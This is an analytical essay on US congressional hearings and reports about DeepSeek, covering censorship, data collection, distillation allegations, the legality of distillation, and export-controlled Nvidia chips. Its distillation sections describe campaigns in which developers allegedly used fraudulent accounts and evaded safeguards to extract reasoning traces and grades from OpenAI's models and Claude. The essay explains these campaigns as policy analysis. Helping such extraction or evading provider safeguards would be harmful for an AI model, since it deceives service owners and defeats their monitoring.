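Allen's answer is clearly right on privacy, but censorship is more complicated. Fist had confirmed to Babin that DeepSeek suppressed politically sensitive information. DeepSeek trained some of that behaviour into the model, so it comes with the weights. But people who have the weights, unlike users of the app, can change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

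Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether Chinese AI products collected data on Americans. Thierer said that the threat was real but that more research was needed on how much they collected and how China might use it. He was right about use but could have been firmer on collection. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) noted that DeepSeek disclosed in its own privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Stoyanovich objected to treating this as a Chinese problem alone. "Our domestic models also ingest all of our data," she said, and their owners did not disclose how they used it. She wanted general rules on data. These would help with American companies, but a US law would be hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, raised a similar doubt about domestic regulation.

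By late 2026 the government was concerned about DeepSeek's model weights as well as its app. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned "DeepSeek technology" from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how the models behaved. Fist had raised the same worry in April 2025.

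### R1's place among other models

According to Nimitz Tech's summary, Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, described DeepSeek's reasoning model as the first from outside the United States. As summarized, this was wrong because DeepSeek itself had released a preview, R1-Lite, in November 2024, and the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of a reasoning model called QwQ later that month. He could defensibly have said that R1 was the first non-American model that both matched OpenAI's o1 and let anyone download its weights. He may have said something like this, since a one-line summary can easily omit a qualification.

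Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more careful. In her opening statement, she described R1 as "on par with some of the most advanced American AI systems" (Stevens, 2025). That was accurate when R1 was released, although OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor to o1. It was arguably more accurate than Allen's testimony that DeepSeek's January models were level with the best American models of summer 2024, before o1 appeared.

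Stevens also mentioned that people had called the release a "sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Thierer liked the comparison, but Fist called it technically misleading. Sputnik was a leap ahead, and the Soviet Union built it with its own technology, which it kept secret. DeepSeek trailed the leading American models by months, used American chips and an architecture that Google researchers had invented, and gave its models away. Its lower costs came closest to a leap, but other developers were also cutting costs.

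Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked whether a country that copied American AI must always lag behind. Thierer warned against assuming so and pointed to Chinese advances in robotics and batteries. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025), the witnesses more generally cautioned against dismissing China's gains as imitation.

Zoe Lofgren (2025), the full committee's senior Democrat, referred to both V3 and R1 in her opening statement. She said they had been released two months earlier, which was roughly right for R1, but V3 was more than three months old. She called export controls necessary but insufficient. She asked about getting other countries to join the controls, and about interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, which might one day help find hidden behaviour. She said less about DeepSeek's costs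 or chips than Babin did.

### Funding, state laws and immigration

Nimitz Tech lists sixteen members who asked questions. Only Babin, Biggs and Kennedy asked specifically about the cost, data collection or censorship of DeepSeek's products. The rest mostly used the company as a reason to discuss American policy, and they divided by party. Miller (2025) reported in *Blocking state AI proposals debated at US House hearing on DeepSeek* that Republicans argued that overriding state AI laws would help the United States compete, and Democrats replied that the Trump administration's cuts to research would do more harm.

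Obernolte asked about the nearly 1,000 AI bills pending in the states. Thierer said they would create a patchwork of rules that small businesses could not manage, and suggested that Congress override them or impose a moratorium. The House passed a ten-year moratorium the following month as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Babin asked whether investment or light regulation mattered more to American AI. Thierer said both were necessary but that freedom to innovate attracted the investment.

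Six of the eight Democrats who spoke focused on research funding, education, immigration or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and tests. TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek* reported that Lofgren accused the administration of "actively sabotaging our leadership". She also said that other countries, including China, were recruiting the technical staff the administration had dismissed.

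Both parties' arguments were about whether the United States would stay ahead in future, and the hearing produced little evidence to decide between them. Neither party's complaint explains how DeepSeek caught up, because most of the state bills had not become law and DeepSeek released R1 on the day President Trump took office, before his cuts began.

The parties were closer on immigration. Issa noted that about 300,000 Chinese citizens were studying in the United States and asked what would happen when they took their education home. Thierer wanted the country to encourage them to stay, and Issa agreed. Encouraging them to stay might well help American companies, but it would have done little to stop DeepSeek. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution reported later that month that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study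 or work.

The dispute over NIST was the most closely related to Babin's question. Fist complained that the government's first reaction to DeepSeek had relied on the company's own account of its models, because the government had no team able to assess them independently. He proposed creating such a team, possibly at NIST, with people who had worked on the most advanced models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared what users would pay, not the training cost Babin had asked about, and found that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less on average.

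## The Select Committee's finding that DeepSeek distilled American models

On 16 April 2025, eight days after the Science Committee's hearing, the House Select Committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on its investigation of the company. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then its senior Democrat, released it jointly. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had relied on "unlawful" distillation to build its model, and called this "stealing" from leading American models. The report's other three findings dealt with users' data, censorship and chips.

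That wording comes from the report's summary. In the body, under the heading "Potential Unauthorized Distillation," the committee made the milder charge that DeepSeek violated American companies' terms of service. The summary also combines three claims: that DeepSeek's staff took outputs from American models, that DeepSeek's model got its abilities from those outputs, and that taking them broke the law. The first claim has held up much better than the other two.

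### How distillation works

A developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher) and records the answers. The developer filters out bad answers, for instance by checking mathematical ones against known solutions, and then trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the remaining answers.

Helen Toner leads CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that developers now commonly use distillation to generate training data. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. Academics also distil commercial models, and the companies that own them mostly accept this if the researchers aren't building a competing product.

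The method that Google researchers published in 2015 was different. It was meant for image and speech recognition, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Applied to language, it would work like this. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent, "Sydney" 7 per cent and everything else 3 per cent. The student learns to match all of those numbers, by minimising

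$$L = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $v$, given the question $x$ and the earlier answer tokens $y_{<t}$.

A customer of a commercial service usually gets only the text, in this case "Canberra". A rival developer therefore has to train on the tokens the teacher actually produced:

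$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Developers use the same formula to train models on examples people wrote. The student's weights don't record who wrote the examples, so an outsider can't tell from inspecting R1 whether OpenAI's models helped to train it. The evidence has to come from the teacher's owner, who can see which accounts sent which prompts, or from similarities between the two models' outputs.

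### Four practices under one name

In the debate about DeepSeek, people used "distillation" to mean several practices. One is training a model on another model's finished answers, which teaches it facts, format and tone, but only indirectly how to solve hard problems.

Training on a model's reasoning steps is more valuable than training on its answers alone, because the student model can learn how the teacher reached them. OpenAI knew this and hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users. The week after R1's release, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Fortune* that o1's visible step-by-step responses might still be enough to help train a rival.

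A developer can also use a strong model to grade a weaker model's answers or to decide which training examples to keep. The weaker model may then never train on text the stronger one wrote, although the stronger one's judgements shape what it learns. When Seetharaman and Arámburo explained distillation for Reuters in February 2026, they described only grading.

The term "distillation" also covered DeepSeek's open use of its own R1 to train small Qwen and Llama models. This shows how well the technique works, though it is not an admission that DeepSeek copied OpenAI. In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that it had fine-tuned the small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored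 only 47 per cent. These results gave American companies good reason to worry about anyone collecting their models' reasoning.

### The evidence the committee had

The committee's main evidence was a letter from OpenAI, from which it printed one paragraph. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in its models to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade responses and to "filter and transform training data". OpenAI also wrote that R1's reasoning structures and phrasing resembled its own models' behaviour, and that DeepSeek had probably used leading open models to create training data as well. Using open models this way may have been lawful.

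OpenAI was an interested party because DeepSeek was offering a rival to o1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price. In March 2025, OpenAI had also urged the White House to consider restrictions on Chinese models. But OpenAI held the account records, so it was best placed to know whether DeepSeek had extracted its models' outputs. The committee published none of those records. The paragraph it printed gives no dates or number of outputs, and does not connect the extraction to the training of R1 or V3.

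404 Media mocked OpenAI for complaining about losing data that it had taken from other people. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's employees did what OpenAI described.

The committee also wrote that American industry leaders had "high confidence" that the distillation had occurred. It did not name them or say how many there were. It is unclear whether they had seen DeepSeek on their own services or were repeating what OpenAI had told them.

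According to the committee, DeepSeek personnel used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and concealed their payments. The committee was describing people who used a commercial service under false names, though its phrase "infiltrated U.S. AI models" suggests a break-in like the one Howard Lutnick had alleged in January.

The resemblance in phrasing is the weakest part of the case because it has other possible causes. By 2024 the web was full of text from ChatGPT, and any model that trains on the web will pick some of it up, which could explain why V3 sometimes said it was ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning can also produce similar habits in unrelated models. For example, DeepSeek found that R1-Zero began to write "wait" much more often as it learned to check its own work. Since OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, only OpenAI could compare that reasoning with R1's.

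### DeepSeek's reply

The committee's report includes no response from DeepSeek. The company gave one in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper after peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

This denies the most serious allegation, but it is narrow. It doesn't cover the use of OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data, which OpenAI had alleged separately. It also doesn't rule out that DeepSeek's employees extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models. They could have done so for an experiment or for a different model, in which case both companies would be telling the truth.

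In the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly. It said it had not intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

DeepSeek also said that R1's first readable reasoning examples came from R1-Zero, which wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems. The researchers kept solutions with correct answers and a readable format, V3 tidied the language, and people checked the results. V3 also graded answers for the part of the training that rewarded helpfulness. It compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores clearly differed. By this account, DeepSeek used its own models for the tasks that OpenAI said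 it had done with OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek has as much at stake in the matter as OpenAI, and it did not publish its training data, so the referees could judge its method but not trace its training examples. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He also thought it too early to draw conclusions about the models' inner workings. Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that R1 had been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could work without those outputs.

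### What copying could explain

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives scores for each stage of R1's training, including scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model rates how good an answer is for an ordinary user.

| Version | Training at this stage | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
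| R1 Dev1 | Thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | First round of reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero gained about 62 points on AIME from reinforcement learning alone, and R1 scored only 1.9 points higher. Even if OpenAI's models had written every training example that DeepSeek added between R1-Zero and R1, those examples would explain very little of R1's ability in mathematics. An intermediate version trained on the first batch of examples did worse than R1-Zero.

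Text from American models could have helped more with general usefulness, where R1-Zero was poor and R1 was good. It could also have helped at the start of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of reasoning from the web, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that text came from OpenAI's models, but so did some of the training data for almost any model trained on the web in 2024.

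These are DeepSeek's own figures. Outsiders can check the final scores because DeepSeek published the weights of both R1-Zero and R1. Other laboratories also soon got the same kind of improvement from reinforcement learning in smaller models. But outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek left anything out of its description of the data.

Distillation does not explain V3's $5.6 million training cost either. Almost all of that sum was for pre-training, and a few hundred thousand answers from another model would hardly change it. Ready-made examples could have saved DeepSeek some earlier research and data preparation, but the figure excludes that work.

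A model's output also doesn't reveal its architecture, or how to keep 2,048 chips running for two months. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development but can't be used to steal a whole model. The Select Committee called R1 "an imitation AI model", a stronger claim than its printed evidence supports.

### Whether it was unlawful

The committee supported the word "unlawful" by quoting OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from extracting data automatically or using its output to develop competing models. It cited no statute or court ruling on distillation. Breaking a contract is unlawful in the loose sense that the other party can sue, but most people who read "unlawful" next to "stealing" will think of a crime.

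OpenAI or a prosecutor might try several claims under US law.

| Claim | What supports it | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | The terms forbid using output to build competing models | It is a private dispute, and a judgment would be hard to enforce in China |
| Copyright infringement | Training involves copying the answers | US copyright requires a human author, and OpenAI's terms give users its rights in the output |
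| Theft of trade secrets | OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden | The law allows reverse engineering, and OpenAI would have to identify the secret |
| Fraud or computer crime | The committee alleged false names and evasion of safeguards | The Supreme Court narrowed the main computer-crime statute in 2021, and the committee did not say which barriers DeepSeek's staff had crossed |

Of these claims, contract is the simplest, copyright the weakest, and trade secrecy the hardest to assess. Under the federal statute, misrepresentation is an improper means of learning a secret, but reverse engineering is not. A company that studies answers it bought openly is probably safe, but it would be in a worse position if it had lied about who it was to reach reasoning that the owner was trying to hide. Toner suggested that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, a court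 might also treat that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

Theft of trade secrets normally involves taking a company's confidential files. In January 2026, for example, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than two thousand pages of Google's confidential files, many of them about its AI chips and data centres. Someone who distils a model gets only the model's replies, not the company's internal documents.

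### The Judiciary hearing of 7 May 2025

Three weeks after the Select Committee's report, the House Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property held a hearing on trade secrets and AI. The House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), shows that the members mostly missed a good opportunity to sort out the law on distillation. Nobody at the hearing mentioned the Select Committee's report.

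Darrell Issa, the California Republican chairing the hearing, said in his opening statement that DeepSeek "contains models that clearly were taken from OpenAI and other sets". Taken literally, this was wrong, because it would mean that DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's weights, and no public evidence suggested that in May 2025 or by December 2026. OpenAI had complained only about the use of its models' output. Issa also listed reverse engineering, which trade-secret law permits, alongside IP theft.

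Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was the most precise of the members. He said that "others argue" DeepSeek had at a minimum violated OpenAI's terms of service to obtain proprietary training data. He thus attributed the claim to others and named a breach of contract, the only legal wrong the Select Committee had documented. The phrase "proprietary training data" was less precise, because DeepSeek was accused of taking answers to train on, not the data OpenAI had trained on. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the full committee's senior Democrat, spoke of economic espionage by China but did not mention DeepSeek.

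Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked whether DeepSeek's progress came from local innovation or from the replication or theft of American research. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, answered, "It's straight-up stealing." A moment later he called the practice "at minimum a legal gray area" and deferred to the legal experts.

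Toner, also a witness, replied that DeepSeek appeared to have followed a fairly standard practice among American developers as one small part of building its model. She agreed that the law was unclear but warned against underestimating DeepSeek's engineers, who she said had been "genuinely innovating" as well as making some use of OpenAI's models. She said that she had no inside information and that OpenAI was still investigating.

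On the public evidence available that day, Toner's answer was better than Jensen's, though she was a little too relaxed. American developers routinely distil models, but usually their own or ones whose owners have agreed. OpenAI had alleged that DeepSeek's employees got around its safeguards, which is not standard practice.

Jensen also told the subcommittee that Chinese firms had replicated American models essentially by harvesting their outputs, spending millions of dollars when the original might cost a billion. DeepSeek's published accounts do not support that explanation, because pre-training made up nearly all of V3's reported cost.

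Two witnesses who discussed the law could have helped Ross. John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at UCLA, had explained that a company suing over a secret algorithm must describe it well enough for the court to know what the defendant took, and can't just say that whatever its AI does is a secret. A company suing over distillation would have to do the same. Christopher Mohr, the president of a software industry association, had said that "legal rights are not the problem", because Congress had already passed strong trade-secret laws and the difficulty was enforcing them against China. Jensen, by contrast, wanted Congress to modernise intellectual property law to deal with distillation, which would hardly be necessary if distillation were already plainly theft. No member asked Villasenor or Mohr whether distillation broke any existing law, and nobody raised copyright in connection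 with DeepSeek.

Ross instead asked Jensen which indicators would show that a Chinese company relied on foreign knowledge. Jensen suggested patents, science education and spending on basic research, none of which would show whether a company had distilled a model.

At the end, Issa asked whether offering models as a service to people abroad gave them what the United States was trying to deny them by restricting chips. He described the problem much better here than in his opening statement, because he recognised that a rival could benefit from a model without possessing it. Toner advised the members to ask AI companies what they logged and how they detected misuse.

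### What the companies disclosed in February 2026

In a new memo to the Select Committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2026), that DeepSeek was using the results to train the next generation of R1, which would be a different model from the one the committee had investigated in 2025.

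Some commentators then made the charge stronger. OpenAI had described free-riding, but FDD, a Washington think tank, titled its 2026 brief *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*.

Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total.

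Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had also used Claude's grades of answers as the reward in reinforcement learning. It had asked Claude for harmless-sounding alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those subjects. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

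This supports one part of the 2025 finding. Anthropic, monitoring its own service, caught DeepSeek extracting reasoning and using an American model as a grader, as OpenAI had described to the committee. Both companies said DeepSeek's staff disguised their use. OpenAI is therefore considerably less likely to have invented or misread what it saw. Johnson's cautious statement also looks sound, since Anthropic likewise described a violation of its terms of service.

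The disclosure is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek created R1 by distillation. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not connect it to any model. OpenAI's memo concerned conduct still going on a year after R1's release. People who used either document to show that R1 was a copy were applying evidence about later behaviour to an earlier model. Neither company claimed that DeepSeek had obtained its weights, so neither document supported Issa's statement.

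Distilling from 150,000 exchanges could matter a good deal in the last stages of training but hardly at all before then. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, the exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But they would amount to nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to make its small distilled models.

Anthropic had the clearest view of MiniMax's campaign, which it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is strong evidence that MiniMax copied deliberately, but it does not show that DeepSeek did.

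Anthropic competes with all three companies and used its findings to argue for export controls, which it had long supported. It wrote that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models, but it published no measurement of how much.

Journalists again misstated the legal issue. Fortune (2026) wrote that the three companies had "violated corporate law", although the Anthropic statement it quoted mentioned only terms of service and regional restrictions. Just Security, a law and policy website, wrote that it was now clear that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of Chinese AI in general, but the February disclosures gave no information about the cost of training V3 or R1.

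### Testimony and warnings later in 2026

The Select Committee returned to the subject on 16 April 2026, exactly a year after its report. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made the fullest case against DeepSeek. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the committee that DeepSeek had carried out the first highly publicised distillation attack to create R1. He quoted the committee's 2025 finding in support and added that DeepSeek had distilled "from OpenAI models", though the original sentence had referred only to leading American models.

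His other evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He said that independent reporting had corroborated the finding, but the two articles he cited date from 29 January 2025, eleven weeks before the committee published it. They reported the suspicions of OpenAI and David Sacks, the White House adviser. In one, Nolan wrote that OpenAI might find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without its internal data.

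Mahmood also cited DeepSeek's R1 paper for the claim that its researchers had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The paper does describe thousands of examples, but DeepSeek says there that R1-Zero generated them. The paper therefore doesn't support Mahmood's claim, though he could have argued that DeepSeek was lying.

Mahmood then took the fact that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled, without considering that V3 might have learned to do so from web pages. He also argued that the steady gap between Chinese and American models, about seven months on average since 2023, was what one would expect from distillation rather than independent innovation. A steady gap could equally come from Chinese developers reading American research, hiring people who know it and working with fewer chips. Mahmood conceded that it was hard to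 estimate how much distillation was accelerating Chinese AI.

Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee six days later. In May 2025 she had described DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models as standard practice. She now said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, and she called it adversarial. As before, she said that distillation gave Chinese developers some benefit but was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up.

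Toner and Mahmood agreed more about remedies. In 2025 the Select Committee had recommended that a federal agency write security standards to protect American models from distillation. Mahmood wanted the government to develop such standards with industry, and Toner wanted it to share threat intelligence and help companies monitor misuse. She warned that a company that restricts access too tightly will also block legitimate customers, because their requests can look similar to a distiller's.

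That April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also issued a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation. He warned that the resulting products might match American models on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Matching scores on selected tests would not show that the models are equally capable, because a distilled model can learn to do well on the kinds of questions its developer collected and still be weaker on others.

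On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). After this, members of Congress who said that DeepSeek had done so no longer had to rely on the word of its competitors. But the advisory described a current practice across an industry, and it does not establish how DeepSeek trained R1 nearly two years earlier.

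In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Settling the question would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on American models' outputs, and only the developers can make that comparison.

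## The Select Committee's account of how DeepSeek got its chips

In the fourth finding of its April 2025 report, the Select Committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted" from export to China. It also saw "growing evidence of a coordinated effort" by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to import banned chips. "Currently" refers to April 2025, and a chip restricted then may have needed no export licence when DeepSeek bought it. Exporters have to follow the rule in force on the day of the export.

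### The 60,000 chips by type

The committee took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, the consulting firm that had also estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek probably had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types. The last column of the table weights each type by its computing power.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | Share of the chips | Share of the computing power |
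| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 10,000 | Until late August 2022 | 17% | 11% |
| H800 | 10,000 | From early 2023 to 23 October 2023 | 17% | 36% |
| H20 | 30,000 | From early 2024 to 9 April 2025 | 50% | 16% |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 17% | 36% |

All four types of chip needed an export licence when the committee published its report on 16 April 2025, because the government had begun requiring one for the H20 a week earlier. The committee's sentence was therefore literally true. The committee probably wasn't counting the H20s, since it recommended in the same report that the government restrict them, but the other 30,000 chips are still "tens of thousands".

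On these estimates, only the H100s would have needed a licence throughout. They make up a sixth of the chips but would supply more than a third of the computing power. DeepSeek could have bought the other 50,000 chips lawfully, but SemiAnalysis's totals don't prove that it did, because they don't show when each chip arrived. A broker could have smuggled in A100s or H800s after their cut-off dates.

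The evidence is strongest for the chips that raise the least suspicion. DeepSeek described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in an August 2024 paper, which the committee cited. High-Flyer had begun building that cluster in 2021, before the controls. The V3 paper documents 2,048 of the H800s. The H20 was openly on sale when SemiAnalysis published its estimate. The committee's only evidence for the H100s came from SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous industry sources.

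SemiAnalysis was also estimating the chips DeepSeek had access to, which could include chips it did not own. Chinese companies could rent H100s in data centres outside China, and US rules generally did not forbid this in 2025. The committee recommended new controls on remote access, which suggests that renting was not already illegal. Even proof that DeepSeek used 10,000 H100s would therefore not be enough to show that anyone smuggled them.

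In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither side published its evidence. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and its sales records would not show resales by middlemen.

In the supplement to its *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 H800s, and acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model. It mentioned no H100s. If this is accurate, DeepSeek trained R1 entirely on types of chip that Nvidia could once legally sell to China.

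### How the claim changed in retelling

The committee used "appears" and "reportedly" in its report but was less careful in the press releases it issued the same day. The Democratic members' release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips" and that the company might have got around export controls to obtain them. The Republican release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), contains the same sentence.

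SemiAnalysis had estimated a stock of chips, not the number used to develop a model. V3's training run used 2,048 H800s, about 3 per cent of 60,000. Experiments would have used more, but DeepSeek and High-Flyer also needed chips for other work. Both releases also put the sentence under the label "Illicit Chip Procurement", which made all 60,000 chips look suspect, although the committee's source gave clear grounds for suspicion only about the H100s.

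The Republican release also got a date wrong. It accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of ordering a modified chip to exploit loopholes "after October 2023 restrictions". The committee had correctly placed this after the 2022 rule in its report. The chip described in the report fits the A800, and the October 2023 rule closed that loophole.

In January 2026, Moolenaar omitted "reportedly" when he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". He cited the 2025 report as his source, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) repeated the sentence in its press release on the letter. The committee had taken the claim from a consulting firm's estimate, but someone who read only the letter would think the committee had established this itself in 2025.

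### Nvidia's sales in Singapore

The committee argued that Chinese companies could also get chips through other countries, mainly citing Singapore. Its chart of Nvidia's revenue showed China with 25 per cent and Singapore with less than 5 per cent in January 2022, but their positions later reversed. Yet chips physically shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest.

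The Select Committee misread Nvidia's filings when it described Singapore as the "destination" of these sales. Nvidia said in its February 2025 annual report that it counted sales by the customer's billing address, that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that the products almost always went elsewhere. For example, a company with its Asian purchasing office in Singapore might pay there for servers that it runs in Australia.

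Singapore's government gave a similar explanation that month. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament that deliveries to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of Nvidia's billings there involved no shipments into the country.

A smuggler could use the same arrangement by having a front company in Singapore order servers for a data centre in a third country, where someone could send them on to China. The gap between billing and shipments would look the same in both cases, so it can't show how much of the trade was legitimate.

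Nvidia billed about $23.7 billion to Singapore in the year to January 2025 but shipped at most $2.6 billion worth of products there. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the remaining $21 billion would buy about 700,000 chips, nearly twelve times DeepSeek's entire estimated stock and far more than most estimates of all smuggling to China. This suggests that most of that trade was not smuggling to China, though a small part of it would still be enough to supply DeepSeek. Finding that part would take delivery records and inspections, because revenue figures don't show where the chips went.

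### The Singapore prosecutions

The committee also said, incorrectly, that Singapore had charged three people in connection with the illegal export of Nvidia chips "to DeepSeek in China". Prosecutors had charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming in February 2025 with fraud by false representation under Singapore law. The alleged victims were companies that sold servers.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) sets out the charges as they stood in July 2026. Prosecutors allege that Wei, Woon and a colleague, Jenny Lim, conspired to deceive the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly said that a company in their own Aperia Group would be the servers' end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it bought and lease them out. Chua mentions DeepSeek only as background, noting that its release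 had raised questions in the United States.

The committee had access to a better account from Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, who said on 3 March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that their final destination was uncertain. In the same passage, the committee cited a Reuters report of his remarks for its figure on shipments. It seems to have taken the link to DeepSeek from a headline on the technology site Tom's Hardware, which it cited for the police raids.

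The committee also pointed out that the arrests came "immediately after" a letter in which its two leaders had warned about smuggling through Singapore, suggesting that the letter prompted them. AsiaOne reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which Shanmugam said did not come from any country.

The servers in this case also have little to do with the gap in Nvidia's figures. Suppliers physically sent them to Singapore, and the accused dealt with server makers, not Nvidia. If the allegations are true, the deception took place one step further down the supply chain and would not show up in Nvidia's revenue table.

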